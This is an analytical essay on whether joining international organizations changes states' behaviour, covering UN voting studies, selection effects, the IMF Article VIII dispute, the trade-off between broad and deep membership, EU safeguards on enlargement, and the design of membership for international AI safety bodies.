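Bearce and Bondanella (2007), in *Intergovernmental Organizations, Socialization, and Member-State Interest Convergence*, ran one of the best-known tests. For pairs of states, they counted the organizations both belonged to and used votes in the UN General Assembly to measure whether the pair's interests grew more similar over time. Pairs with more shared memberships converged, both worldwide and within regions. The statistical support was strong enough to make chance an unlikely explanation, but the effect could still be small.

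Some of the details fit the idea that contact matters. Organizations with little formal structure had no effect. Bondanella's *Intergovernmental Organizations and the Determinants of Member State Interest Convergence* (2009) later found more convergence in organizations with more subsidiary bodies, which give officials more chances to meet. This evidence suggests that persuasion was unlikely in the ASEAN Regional Forum, where Johnston found his main example of it.

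Other findings fit this explanation less well. The effect weakened as the two states became more unequal in power, which Bearce and Bondanella connect with great powers using organizations to coerce others. Bondanella expected officials to be more open to ideas from countries with similar political systems, but found the opposite. She also declined to call the process socialization, because governments can redefine their interests after learning new facts without accepting any new norm.

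In *The Company You Keep* (2010), Greenhill used data on human rights abuses in 137 countries between 1982 and 2000 to test whether a country's record moved toward the records of the states it shared organizations with. He found strong convergence. In *Norm Transmission in International Organizations* (2012), he points out that the result held even when he left out the organizations most directly concerned with human rights, so human rights inspections and courts are unlikely to explain all of it. But a country's record can also worsen to match those of its fellow members, so the finding supports admitting laggards only if most of the other members behave better than they do.

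### What a UN vote measures

Researchers like UN votes because almost every country votes every year, on many subjects. A common method gives a pair of countries 100 points when they vote the same way, 50 when only one abstains, and 0 when they vote on opposite sides. On this scale, the average pair scored about 82 on contested resolutions since 1952 (Mosler 2023, *Seatmate, Votemate*). Most countries agree most of the time, so studies of convergence depend on fairly small differences.

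Those differences can mislead. *Consensus decisions and similarity measures in international organisations* points out that some agreement arises by chance and that the Assembly adopts many resolutions without a vote. The share of resolutions that go to a vote also changes over time. Two governments can therefore seem to diverge or converge because the Assembly has started voting on different things.

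Governments also vote against their own preferences, because donors buy votes with aid and blocs agree on a common line. Chelotti, Dasandi and Jankin (2022), in *Do intergovernmental organizations have a socialization effect on member state preferences?*, interviewed ten diplomats from EU countries and two EU officials about how this works. Members' delegates met every morning during Assembly sessions to agree on their votes. A German official recalled that when Cyprus wanted to abstain on a resolution about Georgia, the other members told its delegates they were blocking consensus. Under Johnston's broad definition, this kind of peer pressure counts as socialization and buying a vote with aid does not, but both produce the same recorded vote.

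Chelotti and colleagues therefore studied the speeches on world affairs that each government gives to the Assembly every September. The diplomats said that EU members do not coordinate these speeches. The researchers used Wordscores, the program Hulvey applied to the internet debates, to place speeches from 162 countries between 1971 and 2014 on two scales. One ran from Russia's position to the EU's, and the other from the American position to the EU's. They then compared each country with its own past, after removing trends that affected every country.

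Chelotti and colleagues found that EU membership went with a larger shift toward the EU than official candidate status did. The shifts were 0.22 points for membership and 0.10 for candidacy on the Russia scale, and 0.20 and 0.08 on the American scale. These points have no natural meaning, so only the comparison between them is informative. Members did not drift back later, and on the Russia scale they kept moving toward the EU the longer they had belonged. These findings count against the explanation that governments moved toward the EU only to get in, because they should then have moved most before entry and drifted back afterward.

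Kelley found that governments changed their minority laws mainly when entry depended on it, which seems to conflict with this result. But the EU demanded particular laws and checked them, while putting much less pressure on applicants over foreign policy, so conditions may work better for changing laws and membership for changing a state's general outlook.

The speeches still do not prove socialization, because membership also gave countries new interests, which could have changed what they said. A country that turned toward Western Europe for its own reasons might also have joined the EU and changed its speeches at about the same time. Comparing it with its own past would not separate the effect of that turn from the effect of membership. Chelotti and colleagues chose the EU because they were most likely to find an effect there, so the result may not carry over to looser institutions.

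### How selection can imitate an effect

Suppose an AI safety body asks its members to test powerful models before release, and that joining it changes no government's behavior. Of 100 governments, 50 are worried about AI and 50 are indifferent. Whether or not they join, 90 percent of the worried governments and 20 percent of the indifferent ones require testing. Forty of the worried governments join, but only ten of the indifferent ones do.

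| Government | Members | Members that test | Non-members | Non-members that test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worried | 40 | 36 | 10 | 9 |
| Indifferent | 10 | 2 | 40 | 8 |
| Total | 50 | 38 (76%) | 50 | 17 (34%) |

Members are more than twice as likely to test, but membership does not cause the difference. A researcher who knew which governments were worried could see this, because 90 percent of worried governments test whether or not they belong to the body. Worry is hard to observe, though, and it can change. A government that becomes worried this year may pass a testing law and apply to join within the same few months.

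If founders mistook the members' 76 percent testing rate for the effect of joining and admitted the forty indifferent states still outside, they would expect about thirty of them to test, but only eight would.

Which states join depends on their friendship with existing members as well as their attitude to the rules. In *Who Joins the Club?*, Davis (2025) summarizes her research on more than 200 economic organizations, most of which have vague entry rules that let members choose whom to admit. Geopolitical alignment, measured by alliances and similar voting in the UN, predicts membership better than a state's economic policies or the quality of its government. Allies also get in faster and on easier terms. The United States helped Japan and South Korea into the postwar trade regime as Cold War allies, while China and the Soviet Union stayed outside for over fifty years.

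Similar UN voting helps predict which states join, which is a problem for Bearce and Bondanella because they also use it to measure what joining changes. If states that already vote alike are more likely to join, finding later that members vote alike is weak evidence that membership changed them. Evidence that members vote more alike each year is stronger, because selection at entry doesn't explain why they keep converging. It is still not conclusive, because two governments that were already drawing closer may join the same organizations along the way. According to Davis, members who fall out rarely leave, so departures probably don't explain much of the convergence.

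Greenhill's human rights result has a similar weakness. Tallberg and Vikberg (2025) studied membership in international organizations between 1925 and 2010 and found that democracies increasingly share organizations with other democracies, and autocracies with other autocracies. A major reason was states' choices about which organizations to join. *Democratization and International Organizations* reports influence in both directions. Democratizing countries tend to join organizations made up mostly of democracies, and those that do are less likely to slide back toward autocracy. If a country in more democratic organizations has a better human rights record, the cause may be its own transition, the influence of other members, or both.

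Comparing members with non-members will also understate the effect of contact if contact changes non-members that take part as associates. Hofmann and colleagues (2023) show in *Porous organizational boundaries and associated states* that there are many such associates. Sweden's contribution to the 2019 budget of the Organization of American States was nearly twice that of Chile, which is a member.

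### The dispute over an IMF obligation

Political scientists' most direct dispute over selection was about the International Monetary Fund (IMF). A state that accepts Article VIII of the IMF's treaty promises not to restrict the payments its residents make for foreign goods and services. Beth Simmons found in 2000 that states that had signed were up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions than similar states that had not. She argued that a government stakes its reputation when it signs.

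von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, went back to the same data, which covered up to 133 IMF members between 1967 and 1997. Signatories restricted payments in 26 percent of the yearly observations and other states in 76 percent. But the change came early. Restrictions became much less common about four years before governments signed, and IMF staff usually urged a government to sign only once it had removed most of them.

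To separate the effect of signing from the reasons for signing, von Stein used linked equations. In simplified form they are:

- Willingness to sign = *a* + *bW* + *u*. The state signs if the total is above zero.
- Tendency to restrict payments = *c* + *dX* + *e*. The state restricts payments if the total is above zero.

*W* and *X* stand for measurable conditions, such as economic growth. The letters *u* and *e* stand for everything else, including political will. She estimated the second equation separately for signatories and for other states.

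An ordinary statistical comparison is fair if *u* and *e* are unrelated. If they are negatively correlated, the governments keenest to sign for unmeasured reasons are also the least likely to restrict payments, so an ordinary comparison overstates the treaty's effect. Von Stein estimated the correlation at −0.53 among signatories and −0.34 among other states, though she could not reliably distinguish the second estimate from zero.

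Von Stein then predicted the behavior of an average non-signatory with both the equation for non-signatories and the equation for signatories. The difference between the two predictions is the estimated effect of signing. It was 13 percentage points in a state's first year without restrictions and almost nothing after that. She concluded that Article VIII mostly screens states, because the effort of qualifying keeps out governments that do not intend to comply.

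Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can both screen and constrain. A government that meant to comply when it signed may be tempted to break its promise in a crisis, and concern for its reputation may then stop it. They also argued that a government may lift its restrictions early because it intends to sign, so that the treaty causes the change before the signature, much as the EU's conditions changed laws before entry. Von Stein had anticipated this argument, noting that states that eventually signed had behaved differently from the others long before signing, and that some signatories later restricted payments again.

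Their statistical criticism was more damaging. Von Stein's model included a marker for the years after a state had signed, which predicts almost perfectly that the state has signed, and a model of this type cannot give reliable estimates with such a marker. Simmons and Hopkins also reran her model with the correlations set to zero, as if there were no hidden selection. The estimated effect in the first year rose only from 9.8 to 13.7 points. Most of the gap between her results and the original ones therefore came from other choices, especially how each model handled the passage of time.

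They then tried to match each of 66 signings with a state that did not sign but had been just as restrictive over the previous four years and was similar in wealth, trade and other respects. To capture political will, they also matched states on openness to foreign capital and membership in the world trade regime. They found good matches for 42 to 47 of the signings. Signing reduced the chance of restrictions in the following year by an estimated 24 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of about 4 to 43 points.

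Simmons and Hopkins make the stronger statistical argument, but matching cannot rule out differences that nobody measured. Both sides accept that signatories were already unusual before they signed. The highest estimate of the effect is about half of the 50-point gap in the raw figures, so a simple comparison would greatly overstate it.

The study is also a poor guide to what happens when a laggard is admitted early. The states that signed had an estimated 43 percent chance of signing on average, compared with only 2 percent for the potential comparison cases. Good matches came from the few non-signatories that looked ready to sign, so the result is weak evidence about states that were far from ready. All the countries were also already IMF members, so the dispute concerns the effect of a legal promise, not of contact with other members.

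### Seats assigned by lot

The surest way to remove selection is to assign contact between states at random. The seating plan of the UN General Assembly does this unintentionally. Each year the UN draws lots for the country that takes the first seat, and the rest follow in English alphabetical order. Two countries may share a table one year and sit across an aisle from each other the next, and the delegation in front of them changes too.

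Mosler reconstructed the seating plans since 1952 and compared them with votes on 5,334 resolutions. Neighbors agreed 0.15 points less than other pairs on the 100-point scale. On some strategically important resolutions, they agreed up to 2.36 points more. But on resolutions about colonialism, delegations that shared a table with a former colonial power agreed with it almost 3 points less. Mosler tested eight seating positions on several subjects, so a few of these results may be due to chance.

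Arias and Bare (2025), in *Proximity Matters*, used the same lottery and found that neighbors vote more alike. The two studies may disagree because Arias and Bare compared countries' overall positions, estimated from their votes, while Mosler compared the votes themselves. Arias and Bare also found more similarity when the same two ambassadors had shared a desk for a long time, as a theory of personal contact would predict, but the effect was too weak to overcome long-standing differences of history and culture.

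Studies of national and European lawmakers also find small effects but differ on whether they last. *Legislature Integration and Bipartisanship* (Lowe and Jo, 2024) found that in Iceland's parliament, which assigns seats by lot, neighbors from different parties were 0.5 to 1 percentage point more likely to vote alike. The effect was gone the next year, so Lowe and Jo suspect that members were taking cues from their neighbors or giving in to social pressure. *Peer Effects in Legislative Voting* (Harmon and colleagues, 2019) found that sitting together in the European Parliament made members of the same party 7 percent less likely to vote differently, and that this effect persisted after they moved apart.

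These lotteries give the cleanest evidence that contact can influence votes, but they test only limited contact. Neighbors in a hall of 193 delegations interact much less closely than colleagues in a private working group of eight, and most delegates vote on instructions from home. The results are a reason to doubt that attendance alone changes much, but they do not rule out a larger effect from the close contact that Checkel considers necessary.

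### Delayed entry and foreign postings

To measure what membership does, researchers would need similar states that joined at different times for reasons unrelated to their conduct, which a lottery among members cannot provide. In 2008 Greece blocked Macedonia's invitation to NATO over a dispute about the country's name. Albania and Croatia joined in 2009, but Macedonia did not join until 2020. A researcher could compare how the three countries' armed forces changed in the years between. The comparison would be imperfect because Macedonia already worked with NATO as a partner and the rebuff affected its politics. Popular votes kept Switzerland out of full UN membership for decades, but Hofmann and colleagues count it among the states that took part from outside. Nobody seems to have used delays like these to measure socialization.

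Assigning foreign postings by lottery would test more directly whether officials change their minds. A ministry often has more qualified candidates than places at its mission in Geneva. If it chose among them by lot, researchers could survey those who went and those who didn't before the posting, at the end of it and several years later, and compare the internal advice the two groups gave. Hooghe and Beyers compared officials with more and less exposure to European institutions, but the officials and their governments had decided who would be exposed. No foreign ministry appears to have tried a lottery, although it would cost little more than the surveys.

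## What early admission costs the existing members

The evidence so far suggests that membership changes laggards slowly, if it changes them at all. In the meantime, a laggard with a vote can stop the other members from doing more. Early admission is worthwhile only if the laggards eventually add more than the other members give up while waiting for them. Political scientists usually discuss this as a trade-off between an agreement's breadth (how many states belong to it) and its depth.

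### The argument for starting small

Many international organizations begin with a few members and grow, and Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998), in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, argued that founders can have a good strategic reason to do this. They assumed that states want different amounts of cooperation, that all members must follow the same rule, and that changing the rule takes a two-thirds vote. On those assumptions, founders get a deeper agreement if they first admit the states that want the most cooperation and admit the others later.

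Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, explains the logic with an example of eleven states that pollute the same body of water. State 1 wants the strictest limit and state 11 the loosest. If a simple majority decides, the member in the middle gets the limit it wants. That member is state 6 when all eleven belong, but state 3 when only the first five do.

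Under a two-thirds rule, the order of entry also matters. If all eleven states start together with no limit, eight must agree to each tightening. They stop at the limit state 8 prefers, because only seven states want to go further. If the first five start alone, four must agree, so they tighten to state 4's much stricter limit. Even if they then admit the other six one at a time, only seven of the eleven will want to loosen the limit, one vote short of the eight needed. The same eleven states under the same voting rule therefore end up with a stricter limit when six of them join after the founders have set it.

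This only works if later states are willing to join on those terms. A state that gets cleaner water whether or not it belongs has little reason to accept a limit it dislikes. The founders therefore need to offer members something outsiders cannot have, such as market access.

Downs and colleagues supported their argument with the history of the EU and twenty environmental agreements. Stone, Slantchev and London (2008), in *Choosing How to Cooperate*, read this evidence as suggesting that gradual growth explains the depth of the EU and of some environmental bodies. They add that France and Germany were wary of enlarging the EU before completing its monetary union, while Britain, which wanted less integration, preferred a wider membership. But the EU's six founders were also unusually keen on integration, which could explain much of its depth whatever order the others joined in. There is no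 EU that began with every country in Western Europe to compare it with.

Stone and colleagues found a similar trade-off in a model without voting. The largest state announces how much members must contribute, and the others decide whether to take part. If that state is very large, it ends up with a small group that contributes heavily, while a weaker one settles for a broad group that contributes little.

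### When members can promise different things

Gilligan thinks the trade-off comes from assuming that every member must follow the same rule. Suppose two states want to clean up a lake and a third does not much care. Polluting more would not help the first two bring in the third state, which wants to keep its own pollution high and has no interest in them raising theirs. All three are better off if the third promises a small cut and the others promise large ones.

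In one of his examples, four states would each emit 1 unit of pollution without a treaty and a fifth would emit 2, for a total of 6. A treaty among the first four reduces the total to about 3.5. If the fifth joins and cuts its pollution only to 1.34, the total falls to about 2.2, because three of the others agree to cut much further in return.

Gilligan also points to treaties whose founders welcomed reluctant states. Twenty-three countries created the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the forerunner of the World Trade Organization (WTO), in 1947. They excluded nobody for being too protectionist, and India, which had some of the world's highest trade barriers, joined the next year. The Montreal Protocol let its members keep using different amounts of the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and it already covered 82 percent of world consumption of the main ones when it took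 effect in 1989. By contrast, the founders of the EU's common currency set strict entry conditions and talked of letting a "hard core" go first, because members had to share a single money supply.

The weak point in Gilligan's model is the fifth state's reason for joining, since it would be better off outside, benefiting from the others' cuts and making none itself. It signs in the model because Gilligan assumes there is no treaty unless every invited state accepts, and he acknowledges that real treaties seldom work that way. In practice, the members may have to pay a laggard to join. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2017), in *Is There a 'Depth Versus Participation' Dilemma in International Cooperation?*, found that more countries join environmental treaties that offer assistance. Specific obligations discouraged countries from joining, but monitoring and enforcement did not. If that holds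 elsewhere, founders who want laggards to join should offer help before they consider giving up inspections.

Separate obligations also make it harder to socialize the laggard. A state that has met its modest obligations is in good standing, so the other members have less reason to criticize it.

### What happened as the trade regime grew

Bearce and Bondanella found that shared memberships bring states' interests closer. In a later paper, *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, Bearce, Chernoff and Eldredge (2021) looked for a drawback to adding members. They estimated how much more two countries traded when both belonged to the GATT, and later to the WTO, and whether this benefit shrank as the organizations grew.

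In the study's main results, belonging to the GATT raised trade by about 20 percent when it had 10 members. The effect became too small to distinguish from zero once the GATT had about 60 members, in the mid-1960s. When the WTO replaced the GATT in 1995, it had stronger rules and 98 members, and the effect jumped to nearly 50 percent. By 2005, with about 148 members, the effect had faded again.

Bearce and colleagues blame consensus decision-making. Any member could hold up a new agreement, and under the GATT a country that lost a dispute could block the ruling against it. The WTO ended that practice, but a single member could still block the appointment of appeal judges. The United States, which was the most powerful founder and not a reluctant newcomer, did so repeatedly, and by December 2019 only one judge was left.

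The statistical evidence is suggestive but not firm. A second method showed the same decline for the WTO and none for the GATT. The researchers controlled for each country's own trade trends, but the number of members grew over time, so anything else that gradually made membership less valuable could produce the same pattern. They also note that the few studies comparing organizations at their founding find little sign of a trade-off, as Gilligan would expect.

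If the effect of joining the trade regime did shrink, that is a problem for clubs too, because it shrank even though countries that joined later generally had to meet stricter conditions. When decisions require consensus, each new member can block them, however well it has reformed.

### A worked example

A simple example shows how these arguments fit together. Suppose five states set up an AI safety body, and the strictness, or depth, of its testing rule is measured from 0 to 10. Three states prefer depths of 9, 8 and 7, and the two laggards prefer 3 and 2. The least willing member sets the rule, all members do exactly what the rule requires, and outsiders do nothing. Cooperation each year equals the number of members multiplied by the depth of the rule.

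A club of the three keen states produces 3 × 7 = 21 a year, or 210 in ten years. If all five states join at once, the rule drops to 2 and they produce 5 × 2 = 10 a year, or 100 in ten years. If all five join at once and membership raises each laggard's preferred depth by 0.5 a year, the rule is 2 in the first year, 2.5 in the second and 6.5 in the tenth, and the ten-year total is 212.5. If the three keen states start alone and the club is attractive enough that both laggards accept its rule and enter after five years, it produces 21 a year for five years and 35 a year for the next five, or 280 in total.

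The last two rows of the table change the voting rule or drop the requirement that all members do the same.

| Arrangement | Total over ten years |
|---|---|
| All five join, and the laggards do not change | 100 |
| Club of three, and the laggards stay out | 210 |
| All five join, and the laggards' preferences rise by 0.5 a year | 212.5 |
| Club of three, and both laggards comply and enter after five years | 280 |
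| All five join, each doing what it prefers, and the laggards do not change | 290 |
| All five join, the middle member sets the rule, and everyone obeys | 350 |

Early admission beats a permanent club only if socialization is fast enough. If the laggards' preferences rise by *r* a year, the ten-year total is 100 + 225*r* for as long as the laggards remain the least willing members. That exceeds the club's 210 only if *r* is at least 0.49. At 0.5, early admission achieves less than the club in each of the first five years, and its running total doesn't overtake the club's until the tenth. Founders should therefore give the early losses more weight if they expect to need strict rules within a few years. They can be more patient if they have longer, since at that rate all five states would be following a rule of 7 by the eleventh year.

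The club's appeal matters even more. To match a club that attracts both laggards after five years, early admission would need their preferences to rise by 1.1 a year, more than twice as fast. The club would reach 224 even if the laggards took nine years to comply and enter, but it would stay at 210 if they never joined. Eastern Europe's governments changed their laws to get into the EU, but Belarus showed little interest in meeting the Council of Europe's terms.

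The voting rule can matter more than either. If the middle member decides, the rule is 7 from the first day, and early admission is the better choice even without any socialization. But this assumes that states preferring 2 and 3 will obey a rule of 7, and they might cheat or leave instead. Letting each state do what it prefers avoids that problem and still produces 290, which illustrates Gilligan's point.

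The numbers are invented, and adding them up treats every state's effort as equally valuable. If one laggard were the main source of danger, moving it from 0 to 2 might be worth more than the depth the others gave up.

### When the laggard is also a rival

The example leaves out costs unrelated to the rule. Some laggards are allies with weak laws, while others are rivals whose security interests conflict with those of the leading members. In *The Role of Rivals in International Organizations*, a review of a book by Davis, Allison Carnegie (2024) sets out the case for and against admitting rivals. Davis found that organizations tend to admit friends first and to ask more of rivals.

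One familiar argument for admitting rivals is that it brings officials into contact. An organization can also restrain a rival without changing its beliefs, as Carnegie suggests arms control agreements and the UN Security Council do. Trade can give companies on both sides a reason to oppose a conflict. Keeping rivals out may leave the world with competing blocs of institutions.

Membership can make a rival richer or give it access to sensitive information, and the other members cannot take that back if socialization fails. A rival may also cheat, or build up economic ties and then cut them off in a crisis. Inside the organization, it can block decisions and push its own agenda until the other members move their work elsewhere and the organization exists in name only. Members also lose the leverage they had while the state was seeking admission, so a government that reformed insincerely, or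 its successor, can reverse the reforms.

Before China joined the WTO in 2001, supporters expected membership to bring it closer to the norms of the trade regime and prevent conflict with the West. Opponents feared membership would make China a stronger competitor. Rivalry returned, although Carnegie notes that some people think it would have come sooner or been worse without the trade.

A better voting rule would reduce the harm a new member could do by blocking decisions, and inspections would reduce cheating. Neither would much reduce a rival's material gains, which depend on what membership provides. An organization that shares only safety methods gives a rival less than one that opens a market or hands over technology.

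Carnegie lists other ways to protect members, including redacted documents, penalties for leaks and smaller groups of like-minded states within the organization. At the WTO, such groups often worked out proposals in what diplomats called the "green room" before the wider membership saw them. She offers these mostly as ideas for research. But Checkel expected persuasion to happen in small, private meetings. If the older members exclude the rival from those meetings, they protect their secrets but lose their best chance of persuading its officials.

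States can also keep two organizations, a broad one for managing the rivalry and a narrow one for closer cooperation. This limits the damage if relations get worse, but it may duplicate work and give the rivals less reason to cooperate.

### Between membership and exclusion

Founders can admit a laggard as an observer without a vote, grant its rights in stages, or give it full rights but keep the power to suspend them.

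Observer status protects the existing members best. If the two laggards in the worked example attend as observers and learn as quickly as members would, the rule stays at 7 and the first laggard qualifies after eight years. The ten-year total is then 224, slightly more than if both had joined at the start. If observers learn only half as quickly, neither qualifies within ten years and the total is 210, the same as for the club alone.

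How much observers learn probably depends on whether they get seats in the technical working groups. Even with good access, an observer may take the work less seriously. It never has to vote, so its ministry can manage with fewer experts. China, by contrast, trained arms control specialists partly because it had a seat in Geneva and needed positions on the subjects under discussion.

Admitting a laggard as an observer also has drawbacks for existing members. *Why It Makes Sense for Ukraine to Embrace Advanced Status* (2026), a commentary from the Estonian think tank ICDS, argues that a seat with speaking rights can be as valuable as a vote where decisions rest on consensus. That makes observer status more attractive to a laggard, but it also lets the laggard influence rules it does not yet have to follow.

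The EU has been debating staged rights because Ukraine wants to join in 2027, before it could complete the usual reforms. Cyprus Mail's *EU executive weighs idea of quick but limited membership for Ukraine* (2026) reported in January on an idea to let Ukraine enter quickly and gain voting rights in stages. Diplomats called this "reverse enlargement". Novaya Gazeta Europe's *EU plan to grant Ukraine accelerated membership despite Hungarian objections revealed* (2026) quotes an EU official as saying "you join and then you get phased in rights and obligations".

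Staged entry has one clear advantage over ordinary early admission. The members keep something to offer, so a state that has joined but cannot yet vote still has a reason to reform. But holding something back also makes the first step less valuable. According to a Financial Times report in The Irish Times, *EU ‘membership-lite’ plan for Ukraine spooks European capitals* (2026), some officials worried that Montenegro and Albania, the candidates closest to qualifying, would feel they were now being offered a lesser prize. Others that had made little progress, such as Turkey, might ask for the same shortcut. An easier route for one laggard can therefore weaken the incentive for the rest, and the worked example does not include this cost.

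*EU Enlargement* (2026), from the German research institute SWP, argues that reduced voting rights would discriminate against new members and do little for closer integration. Checkel's conditions give some reason to agree, since people listen more readily to a group they feel they belong to. But the paper also reports that the governments of Albania and Serbia were willing to accept such terms in return for quick entry. No country has yet joined the EU with reduced voting rights, so nobody knows whether the new member's officials would resent the arrangement or get used to it.

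Suspension is the least restrictive of the three designs. The newcomer has full rights and full contact from the start, and loses its vote only if it breaks its commitments. In June 2026, Germany, France, the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg proposed writing this threat into future entry treaties, along with the suspension of funds and temporary limits on vetoes (Euronews, 2026). They were thinking of Hungary, which had weakened its courts and blocked EU decisions under Viktor Orbán. Marta Kos, the EU commissioner for enlargement, said members who respected the rules would not notice the safeguards, but for those who went backwards they "must bite hard" (European Western Balkans, *Safeguards against backsliding*, 2026).

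Montenegro's ambassador to the EU, Petar Marković, accepted the principle of safeguards for new members, but he asked for the criteria to be settled before entry and objected to limiting a newcomer's vote in advance (Euronews, *Safeguards for new EU members need objective criteria, Montenegro's ambassador says*, 2026). By November, EU ambassadors broadly supported basing Montenegro's treaty on a ten-year probation during which a new member could lose its voting rights (Euronews, *Montenegro faces 10-year probation period after joining EU*, 2026).

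The timing of that agreement matters because a state that has already joined can help block penalties against itself, as Myanmar could in ASEAN. Even when the treaty provides for penalties, the other members still have to prove a breach. *Safeguards and post-accession conditionality for Montenegro*, from the Brussels think tank EPC, points out that governments in Hungary and Poland gradually hollowed out independent institutions without formally breaking the treaties. The EU also monitored the courts and the fight against corruption in Romania and Bulgaria after they joined, from 2007 until 2023, but SWP judges that this was not particularly effective. The entry treaty had allowed the EU to postpone their admission by a year, but the EU never did so.

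## Applying the evidence to an international AI body

Governments have founded several international bodies on AI since 2023. The main ones don't require a state to pass particular AI laws before it takes part, so a stricter body would have to compete with them for members. The table compares four of them, using Chinese official reports, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), and *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) by DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy.

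| Body | Who takes part | How a state gets in | What it asks of members |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Network of AI Safety Institutes | Founders in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US | Having a national institute seems to have mattered | Cooperation on research and testing |
| UN scientific panel on AI | 40 experts from all five UN regions | States do not join | Nothing; the experts write an annual report |
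| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | All 193 UN members | Automatically | Discussion |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 38 founding members, including China, Russia, Brazil and Indonesia | By signing and ratifying its founding agreement | Cooperation on training, technology and standards |

AI safety institutes are government-backed organizations that work to reduce the risks of AI. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, at a summit at Bletchley Park in England. Both test advanced models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks. Of the four bodies, the network of these institutes comes closest to the small technical groups where Checkel expects persuasion. But its funding has been uncertain. The United States promised the network $11 million, about a third of it through an aid agency that the Trump administration has largely dismantled,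 according to Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*.

The two UN bodies reach far more countries but require almost nothing of them. The scientific panel's co-chairs declined to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicize its evidence. The Global Dialogue met for two days in Geneva in July 2026 and will meet again in New York in May 2027, the last session in its current mandate. Few delegates are likely to change their minds in two days of meetings among 193 governments.

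China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on July 16, 2026, and nine more had signed by mid-August. China's legislature ratified the agreement on November 6 (Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption*, 2026). Three days later, China's foreign ministry said China was the first country to ratify it and would welcome more members (Cao and Sun 2026, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*).

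The new World AI Cooperation Organization seems to have little depth. Sun and Zhou (2026) report in *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* that members stay free to work with anyone else and will face no "unnecessary" restrictions on developing AI. Its three priorities, which don't include testing models for safety, are helping developing countries gain skills and technology, promoting industrial cooperation, and supporting the UN's role.

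States can also join the Council of Europe's treaty on AI and human rights, which opened for signature in September 2024 and allows states outside the Council to take part (Council of Europe, 2025). The EU ratified it in May 2026, while Canada, Georgia, Israel and Japan are among those that have signed but not ratified it, according to the Dutch government's treaty database (Verdragenbank's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*).

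### Arguments about who should be admitted

Public arguments for open admission are mostly about fair representation. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said in Shanghai that "every nation needs a seat at the table" (Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*, 2026). When China proposed its organization, the diplomat Ma Zhaoxu said any willing government could join (Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*). These arguments would hold even if membership never changed a government's conduct.

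The British government came closer to following the argument for admitting a laggard early when it invited China to the Bletchley Park summit despite fierce opposition. Singer and colleagues write that Britain considered China's presence critical. China signed the summit's declaration, which warned that the most capable AI models could cause catastrophic harm. But inviting China to a summit committed Britain to much less than admitting it to a permanent body would have.

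The Trump administration has been more interested in keeping countries on its side. Its AI plan calls for countering Chinese influence in international bodies (Basu 2026, *China's Pivot on Global AI*). In June 2026 the United States and thirty-four other countries signed a statement favoring AI-driven growth. The State Department then drafted a letter warning the signatories against "duplicative initiatives" (The Next Web, *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose*). The letter named neither China nor its new organization, and the department had not sent it when The Next Web reported on it that August. A rule against joining rival bodies would be a kind of entry condition, but it would concern a state's loyalties rather than its AI laws. Such a rule would fit Davis's finding that geopolitical alignment predicts which states get into economic organizations.

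Singer and colleagues put less weight on formal organizations. They suggest foreigners should help create conditions in which China adopts shared technical ideas for its own reasons, and they think the results may last longer than a rigid international framework. Their main evidence is how China built its own counterpart to the safety institutes.

### China's AI safety association

When the institutes' network first met, in San Francisco in November 2024, China had no national institute to send and was not a formal member, though individual Chinese experts attended some of the meetings. DigiChina reports several guesses about why China was not a member. The Chinese bureaucracy may have been slow, the organizers may have wanted only like-minded partners, or Chinese officials may have feared the embarrassment of announcing an institute and then not being invited.

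Three months later, at a summit in Paris, Chinese experts launched the China AI Safety and Development Association. It links eight existing organizations, including Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and a research academy under the industry ministry. Its website says it represents China in dialogue with AI safety institutes around the world. As of June 2025, Singer and colleagues could find no evidence that it had its own staff, research teams or budget. Britain's institute had started with £50 million a year and more than 100 employees. The association's website seemed to exist only in English. Its English name put safety before development, but its Chinese name reversed the order.

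Some of this looks like mimicking. The founders called the association China's version of an AI safety institute, and a document at the launch described the work of such institutes in much the same terms as Britain had. But the association's leading figures already knew their subject well, unlike the Chinese diplomats in Geneva, who copied others because they didn't yet know how arms control worked. Andrew Yao, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honor, had said in 2024 that AI would eliminate humanity if people did nothing. Xue Lan had chaired a government advisory body that called in 2021 for AI to always remain under human control. Fu Ying, who presented the association in Paris, was a former vice minister of foreign affairs.

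China had to train specialists after it took its seat in Geneva, but it already had specialists in AI, and they built an association that could claim a seat. Singer and colleagues think these experts were sincerely worried about catastrophic risks, but that the government supported them mainly because it wanted a part in global discussions. The government's support therefore looks more like adaptation, perhaps with some social influence, than like mimicking or persuasion.

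The association could also be evidence for conditionality. If China needed an institute to join the network, the network may have changed China from outside, as the EU changed the laws of its applicants. But China's absence from the network's San Francisco meeting can't have prompted the effort to found one. Chinese experts had publicly discussed the idea in June 2024, and several groups were already competing for the role before the meeting. If there was an unwritten condition, China met it with an organization whose main job was to talk to foreigners. A club that wants members to test their models should make testing the condition for membership, rather than just asking for an institute.

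By June 2025, there was little sign that the association had changed testing in China. Three of its member organizations had evaluated models for safety, but much of that work began before the association existed. Some of their tests are for answers that would damage China's image, and others are for dangerous help, such as help with making chemicals. China has required safety assessments of generative AI since 2023, mainly to prevent politically sensitive output.

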